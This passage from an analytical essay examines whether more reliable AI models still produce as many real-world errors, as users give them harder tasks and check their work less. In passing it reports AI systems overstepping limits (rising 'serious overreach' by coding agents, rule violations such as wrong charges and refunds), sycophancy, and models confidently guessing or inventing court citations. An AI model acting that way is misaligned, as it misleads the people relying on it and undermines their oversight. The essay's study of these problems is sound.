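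Even if the models behind Codex and Copilot were improving, their steady acceptance rates don't establish Claim 2, because the tasks weren't fixed. Maintainers accepted about 82% of documentation changes and 66% of new features. If an agent shifted a fifth of its work from documentation to features, its acceptance rate would fall by 3.2 percentage points even if it did each kind of task as well as before. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also reports 83% acceptance for Codex and 45% for Copilot, so a combined rate would change whenever developers switched between them.

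Whether a change is accepted may depend even more on the project than on the task. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to fix performance problems, such as slow code. Projects that had accepted at most 40% of agents' earlier changes accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had accepted more than 90% accepted 84%. The rise in Devin's acceptance rate could therefore reflect better code, easier tasks or a move to projects that accept more of agents' changes.

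The acceptance rate is also a poor measure of errors that reach the world, because rejected changes never get there. Suppose 30 of every 100 changes contain bugs, and reviewers reject 20 of the faulty ones and accept the other 80 changes. Ten bugs get through. If the reviewers accept everything without checking, the acceptance rate rises from 80% to 100%, but the number of bugs that get through triples to 30. This concern is realistic, because in the projects that accepted nearly all agents' changes, 97% of the accepted Codex fixes had no third-party review.

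Rejected code isn't always wrong, either. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes earlier research in which most rejections were due to abandoned or duplicate requests and failed builds or tests.

A better measure would be how much repair accepted changes need. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, but merged only 54.9% of the accepted ones without further changes. Repeating this count on similar tasks, and tracing later bugs to the changes that caused them, would show whether agents' work had become more reliable.

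Surveys of developers' trust in AI tools can't replace such a count, because trust could also fall if developers became harder to please, as Chatbot Arena's voters did.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions involving material that AI invented, usually citations to cases that don't exist. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases around the end of May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 in late December, and *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported 1,600 the following June. By 10 October 2026 the database had 2,184, according to Vaquill, a legal AI company.

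The list therefore grew by about 83 cases a month in the last seven months of 2025 and about 157 a month in 2026. That is a count, not an error rate. Charlotin notes that the database doesn't track every fake citation or every use of AI in court filings. The number of new cases depends on three things:

new cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share of those that lead to a listed decision

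Suppose the last share stayed the same. If people submitted three times as many AI-assisted filings per month in 2026, the proportion with invented material fell by about 37%. If they submitted only 50% more, it rose by about 26%. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become better at spotting fake citations, which would increase the count even if AI use and errors per filing stayed the same. Some of the additions may also be older decisions that contributors found late.

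Researchers could estimate the error rate by taking a random sample of filings every few months, looking up every citation and asking the authors whether they had used AI. Software could check many of the citations, but the count of AI-assisted filings would depend on authors answering honestly. The researchers would also have to record what the AI did in each filing, to detect any shift in the tasks people give it.

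The other half of the comparison would be a fixed set of legal questions. Leading AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17–33% in a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Running the same questions on each new version of those tools would show how much they had improved, and the sample of filings would show how much of that improvement reached the courts.

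### Fixed questions and live use compared

| Kind of error | Same or similar questions | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in ChatGPT | Fell | No comparable series |
| Sycophancy, GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Fell 64% | Fell 69–75% in early tests |
| Fabricated facts, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Forecast to fall 52% | Rose 20% |
| Concealed uncertainty, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Forecast to rise 39% | Rose 1% |
| Serious overreach by OpenAI's coding agents, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Rose | Rose by a similar amount |
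| Significant problems in news answers | Fell from 51% to 37% | No comparable series |
| Rejected code changes | No comparable series | Fell for Devin, level for Codex and Copilot |
| Invented citations in court | No comparable series | Count rose, rate unknown |

Factual errors have clearly become rarer on fixed questions, but there is no consistent pattern in live use. Sycophancy fell in both columns, but OpenAI measured it too early to detect much change in users' habits. Fabricated facts follow the pattern that Claim 2 predicts, but the simulation and the grader are both too unreliable for the rise to be attributed to harder prompts. For code and court filings, it is unclear whether the share of work containing errors has risen or fallen.

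These counts are not enough to tell whether harder tasks have fully offset the gains in reliability. The rising success rates that Anthropic and OpenAI report for their coding and research agents are still better evidence against a full offset, even though they rely on the companies' own data. The most useful additional evidence would be the share of false claims in live ChatGPT conversations several months after each release, graded the same way as the fixed prompts.

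## Where the edge lies and whether users can see it

The sensible user in the earlier examples knew exactly how a model's chance of success fell as tasks got longer. Real users have to estimate this from a handful of results, and they can overestimate or underestimate the model. The harm from misjudging a model depends on how quickly its chance of success drops as tasks get harder.

### How steeply success falls

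*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) measured this drop across a wide range of paid work. The study started with the US Department of Labor's list of tasks in each occupation and kept those that involve text and that a language model might speed up by at least 10%. The survey covered 6,648 of these tasks, with 12,078 examples. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example, and people with experience of the job gave more than 60,000 ratings of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or above meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person.

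Overall, 60% of answers met that standard, and models did only slightly worse on longer tasks. If a model has a 60% chance of succeeding at one task, it has about a 53% chance at a task ten times as long. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the chance fell from 60% to about 34%. They call the steep pattern a "crashing wave", because models go from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding within a short time. They call their own result a "rising tide", because performance improves on tasks of every length together.

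When success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, users have more reason to try harder tasks. Someone who moves from one-hour to ten-hour tasks sees about seven more failures per 100 tasks, but each success saves ten times as much work. Unless failures have very serious consequences, the longer tasks are worth trying, so a slow decline favours Claim 1.

But it also makes Claim 2 harder to satisfy. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to about 70%. The two slopes give very different estimates of how much longer a user's tasks would have to become to bring success back down to 60%.

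| | Slope in the worker survey | Slope in METR's data |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a task ten times as long, starting from 60% | 53% | 34% |
| Lengthening that cancels a rise from 60% to 70% | 43 times | 2.6 times |
| What a 1.5-hour task would have to become | 65 hours | 3.9 hours |

A bookkeeper can probably find a four-hour job to delegate instead of a 90-minute one, but hardly anyone could replace all their 90-minute jobs with jobs that take more than a week and a half.

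The curve of success rate against task length had almost the same slope for models from 2025 as for those from 2023 and 2024. The sensible user's error rate stays constant only if the curve keeps its shape in this way. The length of task that models could complete at any given success rate doubled about every 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates, because on a nearly flat curve a tiny improvement in success rate produces a huge increase in task length.

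They looked for reasons why their slope was much gentler than METR's. Dropping the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed its slope. Mistakes in the raters' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think the kind of task matters more, since METR's problems mostly have definite right answers.

The survey also left out some features of long jobs. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and Mertens and colleagues told the models to keep answers under 700 words. When an agent spends a day editing files, an early mistake can ruin later steps, but there is little chance of this in a short written answer. For agents, the true slope may therefore be closer to METR's.

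A gentle slope also doesn't mean that the edge of reliability is close for everyone. At an 80% success rate, the longest feasible task never exceeded about five minutes during the study. Someone who needs four out of five answers to be usable without edits would have found AI too unreliable for most of the survey's tasks.

Averages can also hide a sharp boundary between the tasks a model can do and the tasks it can't. Suppose a lawyer has ten kinds of task, and a model always succeeds at six and always fails at four, regardless of length. A chart of success against length would be a flat line at 60%. Legal work had the lowest success rate of the survey's 22 fields, at 49.8%, and no significant relationship between success and length. A lawyer therefore can't avoid failures just by delegating shorter tasks, and has to know which kinds of task the model gets wrong.

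### Success that does not repeat

Those kinds of task are harder to find if the model succeeds at the same task only some of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They ran each task five times, then tried reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats.

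Their reliability score combines consistency, robustness to these changes, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its results. It improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

This doesn't mean that errors stayed level, because the score tries to measure reliability separately from accuracy. For an agent that succeeds at a task in a proportion *p* of its attempts, Rabanser and colleagues define consistency as:

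consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that always fails a task gets the same consistency score, 1, as an agent that always succeeds. If a new model succeeds three times out of five at a task that its predecessor always failed, consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. Low consistency can therefore result from progress, when models start to succeed some of the time at tasks they used to always fail.

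The edge of reliability is still hard for users to see. If a model has a 60% chance of success at a task, a user's first attempt will probably go well, but a user who then relies on the model can expect about 40% of later attempts to fail. Many of the models were also sensitive to rewording, so success with one request doesn't guarantee success with an equivalent one.

Users could avoid this problem if agents could identify their own failures. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent rate its confidence after finishing a task. *Calibration*, or how closely average confidence matches average success, was better in recent models. *Discrimination*, or the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, also generally improved on τ-bench. On GAIA, it did not noticeably improve and got worse in some of the newest models.

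Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 out of 100 tasks and reports 80% confidence in each. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone find the 20 failures, which is why both measures matter. And because these ratings came after the work was finished, even accurate ones would have helped users decide what to check or redo, but not what to delegate.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, so other kinds of work could give different results. Its safety findings were more encouraging. The newest models broke far fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

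### How users overshoot

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give an example of how a better model could fail more often in use. One model can do all arithmetic and nothing else. A second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic and asks it nothing else. After seeing the second handle difficult calculus, the user assumes it can do any maths. If half of the user's questions are then arithmetic and a quarter are each kind of calculus, the error rate rises from zero to 25%, although the second model is at least as good on every question.

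Vafa and colleagues proved that whenever a stronger model gets right everything that a weaker one does, and neither is perfect or useless, some way of choosing questions gives the weaker model the higher success rate. The proof shows only that this reversal is possible, so they also collected evidence on how people choose questions.

In a survey by Vafa and colleagues, people estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model on 18,972 such responses to predict when people would change their minds. They used it to score eight models by how well people's expectations matched the models' actual answers. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.569, for users willing to rely on a model they thought had at least a 50% chance of being right. It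 scored lowest, at 0.379, for users who required 99%, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392.

The reversal at 99% is small, and Vafa and colleagues estimated it from 500 sampled pairs of questions. Participants saw only one answer before judging, whereas a regular user sees hundreds. The result is best read as a warning about models of that period, which could do some difficult tasks yet fail at basic arithmetic. It matters most for careful users, because a few confident misjudgments are enough for them to miss a 99% standard.

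In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people make such misjudgments because they expect AI to struggle with whatever humans find difficult. In their tests, ChatGPT answered 82% of 414 school maths problems correctly, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants still predicted that it would do worse on the harder problems, though difficulty lowered their predictions for ChatGPT only about half as much as their predictions for another person. A success on a hard problem also raised their expectations of ChatGPT more than a success on an easy one.

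Dreyfuss and Raux then tested whether experience would correct the mistake. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. But when the AI had a name and a humanlike style, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a "black box".

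Someone who uses the AI for everything gets 66% of the problems right, compared with 72% under the best policy and about 51% without AI, so overusing it wastes only part of the benefit. The AI's error rate is 34% in either case, so an analyst who looked only at that figure would not notice that people were giving it the wrong problems.

The best-known demonstration that misplaced trust in AI can make people's work worse is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), an experiment with 758 management consultants. Consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and better on 18 tasks within its range. But on a business problem that the researchers had designed to be outside that range, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The frontier is "jagged" because tasks that are similarly difficult for people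 can fall on opposite sides of it.

The researchers chose the tasks, so the experiment measures how much damage a misjudgment does, but not how often consultants would make one if they chose their own tasks. It is also weak evidence about current models, which may handle that problem easily. The jagged edge has moved since 2023, and users have to relearn where it lies with each release.

### How users fall short

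Judging AI by human standards can also put people off a useful tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful. Some mistakes were understandable, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install one, and others were bizarre, such as recommending baby food. The answers were equally useless, but 49% of people who saw the understandable mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the bizarre ones.

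Dreyfuss and Raux predict that users will first adopt an improving technology too late and then use it for too much. While a model still makes silly mistakes, people assume that it can't do difficult work either. Once it impresses them, they trust it with everything. If this theory is right, a user's observed error rate would first fall as the model improved on easy tasks, then jump when the user started trusting it with hard ones. The offset an analyst measured would depend on which period the data came from.

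Newer evidence casts doubt on how much mistakes on easy tasks affect use. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

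The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one error, 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI significantly more, so lower expectations may not always change what people do.

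The exception was people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. Among them, those who had seen five failures on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who had seen five on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. One possible explanation is that people who follow AI already expect it to fail at some easy tasks.

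The bids also varied little with the error rate. A 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents and a 50% chance is worth 25 cents, so if people had bid according to the error rates they saw, the bids would have differed by 20 cents instead of 6. Part of this gap is reasonable, because participants saw only ten examples and had to write their own prompts. If users respond as weakly to a more reliable new model, they will get most of its improvement as fewer errors. However, the experimenters chose the diagrams, so participants could not respond to a more reliable tool by attempting something more ambitious.

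Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care less about whether an AI tool fails in humanlike ways than about how clearly they can see where it fails. For example, nobody is confused that a calculator does arithmetic far better than any person but can't hold a conversation. The pattern of errors in their experiment was easy to spot. They propose testing errors that depend on something obscure, such as unusual characters in a label, because these would be more like the hidden gaps in a language model's abilities.

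Users may also be poor judges of their own habits. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how people said they would like to complete various tasks with how they actually completed them. Almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. More than 21% used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. People used AI significantly more than predicted on eight of 12 easy tasks, whereas predicted and actual use differed significantly on only three of 12 hard ones.

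Surveys in which users describe increasingly ambitious projects could give a distorted picture of the task mix, since people may not count the trivial requests they make in between. Those requests lower the observed error rate.

### Models that guess instead of declining

A model can also end up at the edge of reliability without any change in what its users ask. If its predecessor declined questions it was likely to get wrong and the new model attempts them, some of the new model's answers will be wrong.

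Zhou and colleagues (2024) described this change in earlier generations of models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*). The older models often avoided questions, while larger models with more training to follow instructions gave sensible-looking but wrong answers much more often. Zhou and colleagues also found no level of difficulty low enough for users to rely on the models completely.

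Some recent models show the same tradeoff. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it can't look anything up. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from June 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual accuracy on the AA-Omniscience benchmark but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know.

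The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) created AA-Omniscience to measure both abilities. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. In October 2026, the firm reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Leading models thus differ far more in how often they guess than in how much they know.

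The benchmark's main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Working backward from the published scores gives the approximate results below.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Fable 5.1 has the lowest error rate if refusals count as failures, failing on 32% of questions compared with 41% for Carbon, but Carbon has the lowest by a wide margin if only wrong answers count. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, users would be better off with no answers than with all of Fable 5.1's or Opus 5.5's, but Carbon would still be worth using. The questions are deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to everyday conversations.

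The same choice affects the measurement of the offset. Suppose an old model answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly and five incorrectly, and declines the other 45. Its successor answers 65 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and declines 20. The error rate falls from 50% to 35% if refusals count as failures, but rises from 5% to 15% if only wrong answers do. An analyst who saw this increase in live conversations might conclude that users had started asking harder questions, even though the questions were the same.

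Refusals are also one of the few ways users can find the edge without being misled by a wrong answer. A researcher who asks for the date of an obscure treaty and gets no answer knows to look elsewhere, and may learn not to rely on the model for similar questions. If the model guesses, the researcher can discover that it is unreliable on such questions only by checking the date.

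## Whether people check less as errors become rarer

A user can lose the benefit of a better model without giving it harder tasks. Most people look over at least some of a model's work, and they can correct the errors they find before any harm is done. The rate of escaped errors therefore depends on the person as well as the model:

escaped error rate = error rate × share of errors missed

Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of its answers and the user catches 80% of them. The user then misses errors in 2% of answers. A new model makes errors in only 2% of its answers, but the user has come to trust it and catches just 30% of them, so the user misses errors in 1.4% of answers. The model's error rate has fallen by 80%, but the rate of missed errors has fallen by only 30%. If the user had kept catching 80% of errors, they would have missed errors in only 0.4% of answers.

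Weaker checking doesn't change the observed error rate, but it can make Claim 2 look true to people who count errors from outside. The errors they count, such as fake citations in court decisions and bugs in released software, are ones that got past whoever was supposed to check.

People can cancel only so much improvement by checking less. In the example, a user who stopped checking would let through errors in 2.0% of answers, the same as with the old model. If the model's error rate then fell to 1%, fewer errors would escape, because the user would have no checking left to give up. Careful users can cancel larger improvements because they catch more errors to begin with. Someone who used to miss a fifth of errors can cancel at most a fivefold improvement, while someone who used to miss a twentieth can cancel up to a twentyfold one.

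### People watching machines

Psychologists first measured automation complacency in simulated cockpits. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and the researchers recorded how often participants noticed malfunctions that the routine had missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

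After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. This suggests that the people who missed failures could still monitor the routine but had turned their attention to steering and fuel. But the main comparison is between constant and changing reliability, so it doesn't establish that people check less as a machine becomes more reliable.

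Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested that more directly. In two studies, participants flew by hand while watching simulated aircraft displays for failures. As the system became more reliable, they trusted it more and monitored it less well, and at realistic levels of reliability their monitoring was severely impaired. Their monitoring also worsened as they gained experience with the system. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation on the same research, also found that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often monitored less well overall.

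Bailey and Scerbo also found that people monitored less well when the monitoring was more demanding. If the same is true of AI, users who move to harder tasks will encounter more failures and find them harder to spot.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey found that when machines did more of a job, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people coped worse when the machine failed. This harm was most likely once machines went from analysing information to selecting actions. People make a similar shift when they go from asking a chatbot for advice to letting an agent act on their behalf.

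A complacent operator can miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or follow a wrong recommendation. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that these two mistakes overlap and that attention plays a central role in both.

### Rare errors are harder to see

People who are looking for errors also miss more of them when errors are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for a target, as airport staff search X-rays of bags for weapons. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, their main result was that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

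In 10,000 images, people would miss 350 of 5,000 targets at the higher frequency and 30 of 100 at the lower one. With constant vigilance they would have missed only seven of the 100, so the rare-target effect accounts for 23 of the 30 misses. On these figures, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but the increase is far too small to keep the number of escaped errors constant.

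It comes closer when a particular kind of target is extremely rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one item appeared exactly 1% of the time and another exactly 0.15%, players would miss the more common item eight times in 10,000 searches and the rarer one 11 times. This is an extreme case, because most items in the first group appeared more often than 1% of the time and most in the second less often than 0.15%. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

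The game suggests that how carefully people check depends on how often they see each kind of error, as well as on how often they see errors overall. A lawyer who corrects clumsy wording in every draft contract could still miss a clause that assigns liability to the wrong party if such an error appears in only one draft in a thousand.

Experts doing their normal work have the same difficulty. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the workload of an urban hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the normal workflow than in the later session. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*,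 a researcher on the project estimates that rarity may account for about half of the cancers that screening misses.

*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of the resulting misses disappear if people can correct a hasty answer. Users can't do that when one click on an approval prompt starts an irreversible action. Haste doesn't fully explain the misses, though, because people in later experiments still missed targets more often when they were rare, even when forced to wait before answering.

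Reading a program or a legal argument is also different from searching a picture. A reviewer has to work out whether a step makes sense, and can run the program or look up the case. The rare-target experiments make it likely that people will miss a larger share of a model's errors as those errors become rarer, but the percentages from those experiments don't apply to code review.

### When checking less makes sense

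Checking takes time and catches fewer errors as they become rarer, so it becomes less worthwhile. Suppose an error costs a user $100, a check takes $5 worth of their time, and a check catches 80% of errors. With a 10% error rate, each check prevents $8 of damage on average, so it is worth doing. With a 2% error rate, it prevents only $1.60 of damage, so it isn't worth doing. The break-even point is an error rate of 6.25%.

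| Error rate | Worth checking? | Escaped error rate | Errors and checking, cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 2.0% | $7.00 |
| 7% | Yes | 1.4% | $6.40 |
| 6% | No | 6.0% | $6.00 |
| 4% | No | 4.0% | $4.00 |
| 2% | No | 2.0% | $2.00 |
| 1% | No | 1.0% | $1.00 |

This user never misjudges the model and benefits from every improvement, but escaped errors more than quadruple when the error rate falls from 7% to 6%. They don't return to their level at a 10% error rate until the error rate reaches 2%. Between those two points, the user's whole gain is saved time. In practice the increase would be less abrupt, since people can glance at some answers and study others.

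The blogger John D. Cook describes the same pattern in *The valley of medium reliability*. When satellite navigation was poor, Cook writes, people treated its directions as suggestions. It became dangerous when it was good enough for people to trust blindly, and less dangerous as it improved further. Similarly, the people most at risk from floods live where a flood is possible but hasn't happened yet, since people on a flood plain buy insurance and people on mountaintops don't need it. Cook expects the same of AI, and adds that its failures become stranger as they become less frequent. Strange failures would be especially hard to catch if people mostly notice the kinds of error they have seen before.

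The valley is the claim that escaped errors will rise for a while as models improve, and then fall. Cook offers examples instead of measurements, so readers can't tell from the post where today's models are on the curve.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, models this formally. A recruiter sees an AI's signal about a job candidate and can spend effort, *C*, to learn for certain whether the candidate is good. The recruiter investigates only if the signal leaves the chance that the candidate is good between *C* and 1 − *C*. The recruiter always investigates, and so always decides correctly, if the AI is useless, and has no need to investigate if it is perfect. In between, the recruiter sometimes trusts a wrong signal, so decisions get worse before they get better as the AI improves. Decisions are perfect with a useless AI because the model assumes that effort always reveals the truth,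 which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is unrealistic.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applicants for a job that required mathematics. The applications used data from an international skills test, so the correct answers were known. Recruiters received recommendations from a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Their instructions described how good the AI was, and more accurate recruiters earned a bigger bonus.

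They judged the first four applicants without help and the next eight with the AI, learning after each decision whether they had been right. The main test was the remaining 32 applicants, for whom they got no feedback. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application, uncovered more information, were less likely to accept recommendations automatically and were more accurate than recruiters with the 85% AI. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

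Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the accuracy figures from Dell’Acqua's regression results and drew a different lesson.

| Support | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The better AI made ten fewer errors per 100 applicants, but the recruiters' final decisions were no more accurate. Recruiters using it were right 74.4% of the time, and would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They must therefore have overturned more than ten correct recommendations per 100. Most of the lost improvement came from these bad corrections, not from AI errors that recruiters failed to catch. Collins concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

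Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The two groups were only one point apart on the simple measure of right and wrong decisions. The gap was clearer on a measure that included recruiters' confidence, but it only just reached statistical significance, with added controls. The instructions also differed in more than the percentages. For example, they said the better AI had performed "very well" and the worse one "well". Collins is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. These results bear most directly on complacency, and they support the idea that people put in less work when they know the AI is better.

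### Telling a sensible cut from complacency

A fall in the share of errors caught can come from two changes, which a researcher can measure separately:

share caught = share of answers checked × share of errors caught when checking

The user who went from catching 80% of errors to catching 30% might now check only 37.5% of answers, as carefully as before, which would cut checking time by more than 60%. Or the user might still check every answer but notice only 30% of the errors, which saves no time unless the checks have become quicker. Checking fewer answers could be a sensible choice, but noticing fewer errors while checking them all looks like the rare-target effect, which people don't choose and can do little to resist. Scientific American's researcher says that telling yourself the search is important isn't enough.

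*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, but that target frequency influenced their searches more than reward did. If a large bonus for finding errors barely changes how often users detect them, users probably miss errors for some reason other than deciding that the search isn't worth the effort.

A sensible user also checks according to the stakes. At a 2% error rate, the $5 check in the earlier example is worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than about $313. Someone who stops checking party invitations may be using their time well if they still read every contract, but is probably complacent if they stop checking contracts too. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. This could be a sensible change of the same kind, but interruptions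 alone don't show how many errors they catch.

The most direct test is to make the model worse without warning and see whether users check more. Sensible users would, but only if they had kept checking a few answers and so could notice the change. If a user spot-checks 20 answers and catches 80% of the errors in them, the chance of finding at least one error is 28% at a 2% error rate and 81% at a 10% error rate. Giving up the last few checks saves little time and removes the user's main warning that the model has changed, so stopping completely is harder to justify than cutting back.

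As with the choice of tasks, checking less can be sensible for the person checking but bad for other people. A clerk who loses no money when a benefit decision is wrong has no financial reason to check it, whatever the error rate.

### More output than anyone can read

Anthropic's employees can no longer check everything their Claude agents produce, although studies of machine monitoring assume that a person could. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, found that reading all the agents' output would take even non-technical employees half their working week. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour worked by employees.

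The weekly reading time per person varies widely by department. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, quotes the study's estimates of 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who read for 40 hours a week would get through about 9% of the engineering total. These estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words per minute, which is fast for anyone looking for mistakes in code.

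The figures also overstate the problem because much of what an agent writes may not need reading. An engineer can run a program without following every step that produced it. The figures measure the amount of text, not how many errors people miss. They do show that these employees have to choose what to check, whether or not they trust Claude.

When people get more answers from a model, they can miss more errors even if they check as carefully as before. Suppose someone has time to check 100 answers a week and catches 80% of the errors in them. With 100 answers and a 10% error rate, they miss two errors. If a better model produces 500 answers with a 2% error rate, there are still ten errors a week, but the person checks only a fifth of the answers, so on average they catch 1.6 errors and miss 8.4. The share of answers with a missed error falls slightly, from 2.0% to 1.7%, but the number of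 missed errors more than quadruples.

Anthropic's employees are spending more of their time on supervision. According to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a human, and the share of interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that employees take on harder problems as soon as a new model is available, so they may be checking less thoroughly while working on harder tasks.

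Agents are bad at signaling which requests need a person's attention. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared them to children who call for help with a juice box as urgently as for a bleeding finger. If nearly every request is trivial, the person approving them is likely to miss a dangerous one because it is rare, just as screeners miss weapons that rarely appear.

The old pattern is only partly established for language models. Some people accept AI work with little review, as the unreviewed Codex fixes on GitHub showed, but that doesn't mean they check less because models have improved.

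One result from Anthropic's study is somewhat reassuring. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, people deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by humans. If weak checking were letting through many obvious bugs, agents' code would probably need reversing more often. But this comparison leaves out subtle bugs that nobody has found yet and bugs that someone repaired without removing the code.

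People may also lose the ability to check. In Anthropic's earlier staff survey, some employees worried that they were losing the deeper skills for writing and critiquing code. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) cites evidence of a similar loss among students. In a 2025 field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students with an ordinary GPT-4 interface did better while they had it, but worse than a control group once it was removed. A tutoring version of GPT-4 largely prevented the loss. A programmer whose skills faded like this would miss more errors even while checking as often and as carefully as before.

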